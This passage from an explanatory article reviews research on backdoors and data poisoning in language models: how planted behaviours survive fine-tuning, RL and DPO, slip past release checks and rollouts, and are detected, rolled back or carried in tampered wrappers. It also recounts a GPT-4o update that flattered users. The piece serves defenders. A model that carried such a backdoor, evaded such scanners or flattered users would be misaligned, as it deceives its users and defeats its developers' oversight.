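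To simulate a developer adopting such a model, the researchers then gave each one 3,000 steps of SFT on successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of RL on coding tasks. SFT cut the ASR to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. After RL, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

Each rate comes from 100 test inputs with one answer each, so the difference between 7% and 8% is a single answer. A measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%, and a measured rate of 7% with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The drop during SFT is far too large to be due to chance, but 100 inputs are too few to tell whether RL had a small effect.

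The trigger's position also affected the ASR. The rates above are for triggers at random points in a coding session. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible point instead, the 7-billion-weight model's ASR after SFT was 2%. A developer who tested only that position would have concluded that SFT had almost removed the backdoor.

RL probably left the backdoor in place partly because the model never lost reward for sending credentials. The reward depended on whether the model fixed the software, and the clean tasks presumably never contained the trigger. The missing trigger can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT data presumably lacked it too, and SFT removed most of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result for RL from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which RL made agents better at their tasks and left the attack success rate about the same.

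Zhan and colleagues also show that a supplier can make a backdoor more persistent before releasing the model, so their figures for an ordinary backdoor are not an upper limit.

SFT seems to have had opposite effects in these two experiments. It raised the single-answer rate for the ordinary trigger from 3.8% to 48.7% in the 4-billion-weight model with a backdoor from pretraining, but cut it from 100% to 20% in the supplied 7-billion-weight model. This is probably because the supplied model could already respond in the format of the test, so only the weakening effect of SFT was visible. SFT may also have weakened the backdoor from pretraining, but the 4-billion-weight model was learning the chat format at the same time, which would have hidden the loss.

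### Clean training that keeps going

A developer who updates a model every week keeps training it after post-training ends. Souly and colleagues tested how a backdoor fades during longer training. Once the trigger made Pythia switch to German nearly every time, they continued pretraining the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

Souly and colleagues tested three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. The attack success rate fell slowly in all three, but at different speeds, and two of the curves crossed. The backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues don't think three cases are enough to say which kinds of poisoning last longest. But unless the crossing was noise, testers who compare two markers after a couple of updates could be wrong about which will last longer.

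In another run, the researchers added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and followed the model through the last 1,000 or so clean steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped by about as many points between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 400 and 800. A half-life calculated from the first few measurements would therefore be too short. The learning rate was at its lowest during these steps, which probably slowed the decay.

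At first, this model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected that quickly, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A backdoor can therefore become harder to find by accident during clean training even though it still works, so a falling false trigger rate doesn't mean that the backdoor is disappearing.

Fine-tuning on clean data came closer to removing a backdoor completely. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones they had used.

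Far fewer examples were enough when the clean data taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. For models that switched to German after a trigger, Souly and colleagues wrote questions in German with answers in English. A hundred of these examples brought the ASR of a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, though not to zero. With 2,000, the ASR of a poisoned Pythia model fell almost to zero. A developer can write such data without knowing the trigger, but has to know or guess the planted behaviour.

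Clean training on unrelated material can leave a planted behaviour almost unchanged. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied an outsider who publishes a dataset of worked reasoning, changing the reasoning in a few examples but not the questions or the correct answers. In one test, 10 altered examples out of 1,000 made a 14-billion-parameter model recommend a made-up textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, a subject none of the 1,000 questions covered.

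The researchers then trained a poisoned 14-billion-weight model for three passes over a clean dataset of the same size. The attack success rate went from 81% to 80%. When they mixed the clean data with the original dataset, which still contained the altered examples, the rate was 83%. They tested each model on 100 questions, so these differences are too small to mean anything. The clean training was also brief, at 1,000 examples.

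Chaudhari and colleagues tested DPO on a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, using 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning. The ASR fell from 60% to 56% after one pass through the pairs and to 51% after two, but with 100 test questions this drop could easily be chance. Over the same two passes, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 63.8% to 51.2%. That drop is too large to be chance, so the clearest effect of DPO was to make the model worse at mathematics.

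Most of these experiments use one long round of clean training or a fixed series of stages, and none closely reproduces a company's weekly retraining on new material from its users. Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing a second update when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model further. New data weakened the backdoor far more than repeating the old data did, but this result comes from only one model.

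### Why the results disagree

The table uses single-answer rates for the backdoors from pretraining, because the other studies scored one answer per test input.

| Study and model | Where the behaviour was planted | Later clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Backdoors*, 4 billion weights, ordinary trigger | Pretraining | DPO and RL | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, 4 billion weights, rare trigger | Pretraining | DPO and RL | 2.2% | 1.8% |
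| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Model from a supplier | SFT and RL | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Model from a supplier | SFT and RL | 100% | 8% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | 2,000 examples that teach the opposite | High | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 general examples | Varied with the dose | Near 0% |
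| Chaudhari and colleagues, 14 billion weights | SFT | Three passes through 1,000 examples | 81% | 80% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 3 billion weights | SFT | Two passes of DPO | 60% | 51% |

Within a single experiment, more clean training usually left less of the injected behaviour, but the amount of clean training is a poor guide to differences between experiments. The SFT stage in *Agentic Backdoors* ran for about 11,000 steps, nearly four times as many as Zhan and colleagues used, and the largest model still showed the behaviour in about half of its answers to the ordinary trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hundred well-targeted examples were enough to weaken a backdoor considerably.

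The stage at which the behaviour entered doesn't explain much either. Behaviours planted during pretraining can last, despite the contrast between Zhang and colleagues' safety bypass and Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors. The other three behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted survived, as did the command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors*. Results for behaviours planted during fine-tuning vary just as widely. What Chaudhari and colleagues planted hardly changed under clean fine-tuning, the behaviour in Llama nearly disappeared, and a single clean round of DPO deactivated one described in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

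The stages are hard to compare because the studies used such different amounts of poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors* used about 500,000 documents in its main experiments, while Chaudhari and colleagues altered ten examples. A fair comparison would require planting the same behaviour in the same model at two stages, bringing both versions to the same starting attack success rate, and then giving them identical clean training. None of these studies did this.

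Model size may affect how well a model learns a behaviour more than how long the behaviour lasts. With the ordinary trigger in *Agentic Backdoors*, the single-answer rate after RL was 0.7% in the smallest model, 10.9% in the middle one and 50.9% in the largest. The rates were already similar after SFT, at 0.7%, 14.1% and 48.7%. Between SFT and the end of RL, the middle model kept 77% of its rate and the largest kept all of it, a small difference given how much the seeds varied. The experiment can't show whether larger models learned more in pretraining or lost less during SFT.

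Zhan and colleagues' results show no upward trend with model size. Their 7-billion-weight model retained the most injected behaviour after SFT, while the models with 3 and 30 billion weights retained almost the same amount. The largest model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any given token, so it may act more like a small model. It also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, which makes it a poor test of size. In Zhang and colleagues' study, size clearly affected only how well the models repeated private text.

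The best-supported explanation for why some injected behaviours last longer than others is the nature of the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used the same models, dose and post-training for four behaviours, and only the safety bypass showed no measurable increase afterwards. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests and presumably none about producing gibberish after an odd phrase. The result for German questions with English answers also fits this explanation, because a small amount of data worked well when it directly opposed the behaviour.

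The survival of the command backdoor also suggests that the type of behaviour affects how long it lasts. Its post-training used safety data from the same collection as Zhang and colleagues', which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor appeared in response to ordinary requests, so the safety data provided little training against it. The type of behaviour can't be the only factor, because the same command in the same model had a final rate of 50.9% with one trigger and 1.8% with the other.

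A harmless marker, such as a lighthouse keeper, will probably outlast a harmful behaviour that safety training opposes, because later training is unlikely to include data that opposes the marker. If the marker survives DPO and RL, the developer learns that those stages don't reliably remove planted material, but not that a safety bypass would have survived them. Testers could use Souly and colleagues' language switch as a second marker, because it is harmless and they can add clean data that opposes it, much as safety data opposes a safety bypass.

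## Do release checks, monitoring and rollback stop the behaviour?

A developer can't count on later training to remove a planted behaviour, so it has to catch the behaviour before release or soon afterwards. The deployment part of an exercise tests whether the developer would catch it in that time.

On Monday, the tool company's altered model goes through the usual release checks inside the test copy. It tells the lighthouse story in 12% of its answers about the Orvane wrench, and the plan's limit is 5%, so the checks should stop it. The checks are 2,000 questions about the company's real products, its returns policy and the safe use of tools. The altered model answers 91.5% of them correctly, compared with 91.3% for last week's model, so the software approves it.

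### Why benchmark scores barely move

None of the 2,000 questions mentions the wrench, and adding one that does would hardly change the score. If the model answered that question wrong 12% of the time, its average would fall by 0.12/2,000, or 0.006 percentage points. Chance alone moves a score on 2,000 questions by about 0.6 points.

Published backdoors are just as hard to detect from average scores. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their poisoned agents on 18 benchmarks, and the versions with 8 billion weights averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. They lost 6 to 8 points on one test of tool use, but a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poisoned half lost about as much, so the fine-tuning caused the drop. Four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety didn't distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one either, and the poisoned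 models scored higher on one of them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoors that worked on more than 94% of triggered queries and lowered the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by less than 1%.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guidance page for cloud customers, recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and looking for drops in specific areas as well as overall. This is sensible, but it works only for areas the test data covers. If the tool company adds 20 questions about the Orvane wrench, it will catch this marker but not a later one that the questions don't cover.

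The company could instead write new questions every week from its own training data. Software would group the week's conversations by subject, pick out subjects that have suddenly become common, and ask both the old and new models about each. A cluster of 120 conversations about a product the company doesn't sell should stand out. If the software asked 20 questions about that product, a model that tells the story 12% of the time would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.88^20) of telling it at least once. Someone would still have to notice that the story is false, and an attacker who spread the 120 conversations over many products would be harder to catch.

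### What a limited rollout would reveal

Many developers first release a new version to a small share of users. The tool company's exercise stops before any customer sees the altered model, so the testers have to estimate what such a rollout would reveal. Suppose 100 customers a week ask about the wrench, and one in ten of those who hear the story complains.

If every customer gets the new model, about 12 hear the story in the first week, and the chance of at least one complaint is

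1 − (1 − 0.12 × 0.1)^100 ≈ 70%.

If only 5% of customers get the updated model, five of them ask about the wrench. There is a 53% chance that none of the five hears the story, and only a 6% chance of a complaint. The limited rollout protects most customers, but the company would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. A limited rollout is much better at exposing faults that affect nearly every conversation.

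Release checks can miss a fault even when no attacker is involved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every check.

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls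 its explanation an early assessment and describes no control run without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users react to different versions, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

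The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, about three days after the rollout began. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the full reversal came about five days after the rollout began. Users could notice this fault in ordinary conversation. A false story about one wrench would be harder to notice and could last far longer.

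The A/B test was a weak check partly because it measured user approval, as the new reward did, so an outsider who rates answers could influence both. At the tool company, the forty accounts used to praise the lighthouse story during training could be used again during a limited rollout to make the altered model look like an improvement. At least one release check should therefore not depend on users' ratings.

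OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. The tests should catch the same fault if it returns. Being willing to block a launch is more useful against a fault nobody has thought to test for, provided someone notices it and the company listens.

### Searching for an unknown backdoor

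Several methods look for a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out phrases that recur. It then ranks these phrases by how strongly each draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable it makes the output. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

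Another approach is to inspect the suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary. These scores alone were almost useless, because the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. The highest-ranked token was then usually part of the trigger.

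In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain a trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models still differ on prompts close to it. The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by the size of this difference, and groups related to the backdoor ranked far higher than expected by chance. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is fair for a backdoor about Harry Potter but doubtful for one about the Orvane wrench.

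Other methods need someone to use the model. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for agents in which a small classifier screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justified the command. They also ran their poisoned models at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, and found that the planted command sometimes appeared without its trigger. Linear probes are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity while it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 2024 research in which these probes detected triggered inputs to sleeper-agent models, though they had not encountered the trigger before.

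| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The weights, the original model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 small models | 0 of 6 clean models with an adjustment for different training settings, 2 of 6 without |
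| High temperature, Pallakonda and colleagues | The weights, and a way to recognise the planted command | The command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts at the highest temperature | 0 in 12,000 trials with a clean model |
| Command monitor, Pallakonda and colleagues | Only the agent's commands and conversations | 100% of uses of one planted command | 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Linear probes | The model's internal activity as it runs | Triggered inputs scored above ordinary ones over 99% of the time | Depends on where the defender sets the threshold |

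The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula used earlier for counts of zero, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. At that rate, a company that scanned a new model every week could face ten or eleven false alarms a year. The monitor's false-alarm rate is much more precise because it comes from thousands of commands. An agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms a day. The monitor's detection rate is less informative because the test repeated a single malicious command.

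None of these methods works on every kind of backdoor. Microsoft says that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model, which are similar to test markers. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised examples. *SpecGuard* (2026), another monitor, compares a model's output with the predictions of a smaller model. It missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries in its main experiments, but those backdoors worked nearly every time. When a trigger fails, the output has nothing unusual to detect. Most of the false alarms came from short, ordinary answers.

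Model size is another limit. Khilar's 14 successes were on models with fewer than half a billion weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that weight analysis is fast but gets much worse on large, complex models. Working backwards to find the trigger did better in the programme's competitions but took much more computing.

An attacker who knows the method may also be able to evade it. Khilar tested this and found that one such attacker could hide the trigger completely while the backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only one kind of attack on their own method, and report that it failed unless it also weakened the backdoor.

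Most of these searches would probably miss the tool company's marker, because the story appears in only 12% of the model's relevant answers and is worded differently each time. The company can test this on the six models it already has, three with the marker and three without, by running a scanner on all of them without telling the operator which is which. A scanner that flagged three models at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking exactly the three with the marker.

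### Restoring last week's model

The testers next rehearse a rollback in the copy. Restoring last week's model takes 40 minutes, and the restored model gives the false fact about the lighthouse in none of 500 answers. The next update runs on Sunday. The company doesn't want to lose a week of customer conversations, so it trains the restored model on both the previous week's data and the new week's. That data still includes the 120 planted conversations, and the resulting model gives the false fact in 57 of 500 answers.

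AWS recommends keeping old versions of both the training data and the models, and having a rollback plan. A company that has only the old models can undo a release but may not be able to rebuild the versions that came after it. How far to go back depends on when the planted material arrived. If the tool company had noticed the story only after three weeks, the two later versions would have inherited it, and the company would have needed to return to the last model trained before the first planted conversation.

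By then the training data would also contain conversations in which honest customers had heard the story and rated it highly. Deleting everything from the forty suspicious accounts would leave those conversations in place, so the company also has to search by content.

A change to the system prompt, such as the one OpenAI made on the Sunday night, limits the harm while a company prepares a rollback, but it doesn't change the weights. If the tool company tells its assistant never to discuss where a tool's name comes from, the story may disappear from its answers but come back when an engineer shortens the instructions a month later.

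Repairing the altered model would avoid retraining, but it is hard to do reliably. The TrojAI report calls removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that improved removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Knowing where a backdoor shows up in the weights doesn't necessarily help. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

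The tool company can reasonably claim to have removed the behaviour if it can show that:

- a search of every dataset and backup finds neither the 120 conversations nor later ones that repeat the story, and the manifest for the new training run contains none of them;
- the new model started from a checkpoint older than the planted conversations and trained only on the purged data;
- on the same questions, the new model shows no more of the behaviour than a control that never saw the planted conversations;
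- the saved altered model still tells the story when asked those questions, so the test can still detect it;
- the result holds after several more updates.

As in the ten-week test, 500 questions would be too few to support a claim that the behaviour has been removed. The later updates matter because a forgotten copy of the data may feed into training only occasionally.

If planted material entered a model through pretraining, the developer may be unable to afford a new pretraining run. It can delete the planted pages from future datasets and report how rare the behaviour has become, with an upper limit on its frequency, but it can't claim to have completely removed the behaviour from the current model.

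### Code, model files and configuration

Customers use a product that combines model weights with software libraries, prompt templates and settings. Outsiders supply some of these added components, and retraining the model can't fix a fault in them.

An outsider with a stolen password doesn't have to get past any data filter. Hawkins and Thompson work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks. Their paper *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* examines three services that companies use to store data and to train and deploy models: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. In their scenarios, the attacker phishes a data scientist or finds an access key left in public code. The stolen credentials give access to whatever that employee could reach, including private training data and finished models. The full paper also demonstrates changes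 to the training data.

These attacks use valid credentials, so a software patch wouldn't stop them. For Azure, the recommended defences include limiting who can reach which data, restricting network connections and keeping an inventory of models and datasets. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these services and released a tool that lets defenders simulate it. The tool company could run a small version of this test in its copy by using an ordinary engineer's key to change one harmless record after the filters have run. If no alert appears and the training run reads the changed record, the company has found a route with an admission rate of 100%.

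Outsiders can also reach a model through the software used to train it. In 2024, Khan and Stawinski of the security firm Praetorian described faulty settings in the build system of TensorFlow, a widely used library for training models. A build system turns a project's source code into the release people download. According to Smith and Ingram, the settings would have let an attacker take over the build machines, publish malicious releases and steal an access token. TensorFlow has dealt with many of its reported weaknesses, but it still supports some older model files in a less secure way.

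Another library attack, on TensorFlow's main rival PyTorch, did reach users. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a PyTorch component, and the standard installer chose it over the real one. The malicious package collected user names, system settings and private files. The models on those computers could still have passed every test of their answers.

Templates and settings can change a model's answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left 15 models unchanged but altered the wrapper, which is the code that prepares prompts and formats replies, and its settings file. The altered wrapper added harmless text, such as a banner, to the models' replies. On the five models in the main experiment, this text appeared 91% to 100% of the time. Scores on six of seven standard tests moved by less than 2 percentage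 points. The score on the seventh, an image-captioning test, fell by about 11 points because the added text counted as part of the caption, and it recovered once the researchers removed that text.

Arif and colleagues then tested what happens when developers sign the weights and software packages but leave out the wrapper and its settings. The added text still got through 75% to 82% of the time. The signatures probably didn't cause the drop, since they didn't cover the altered files. Signing the whole bundle blocks the change, because the altered wrapper no longer matches its signature. The demonstration also depends on a secret value supplied when the software runs, so an outsider who only publishes files might not be able to activate it.

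Testers can find out whether a behaviour comes from the weights or the wrapper by running the same weights in a wrapper they trust. If the behaviour disappears, the company should check its templates before it retrains anything.

### What signatures and records prove

A signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key. Provenance records describe how someone produced the file. Both help investigators, but neither tests how a model behaves.

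| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | The weights are the ones the key holder signed | What the model learned, and which wrapper runs with it |
| Signature on the whole bundle | Nobody changed the weights, wrapper or settings after signing | Whether they were safe when signed |
| Build record | Which source code and machine produced the release | Whether an attacker controlled the machine |
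| Training manifest linked to a checkpoint | Which data the run used | Whether an outsider planted any of it |

A signature also helps only if the recipient knows whose key to expect, because someone who alters a popular model and republishes it can sign the new version with their own key. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run compressed copies of models that third parties have repackaged, and a repackager could add a backdoor as easily as the original publisher.

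If a real customer had planted the lighthouse story, the tool company's own pipeline would have trained, approved and signed the model, with a valid signature and an accurate build record. The training manifest would have listed all 120 conversations, which would have helped the company find them once somebody complained.

The testers can still check that the signatures expose changes made after signing. In the copy, they change one word of the signed prompt template and try to deploy it, then do the same with a settings file and with the weights. The deployment software should refuse all three. If it accepts the altered template, the company's signature covers too little of the product.
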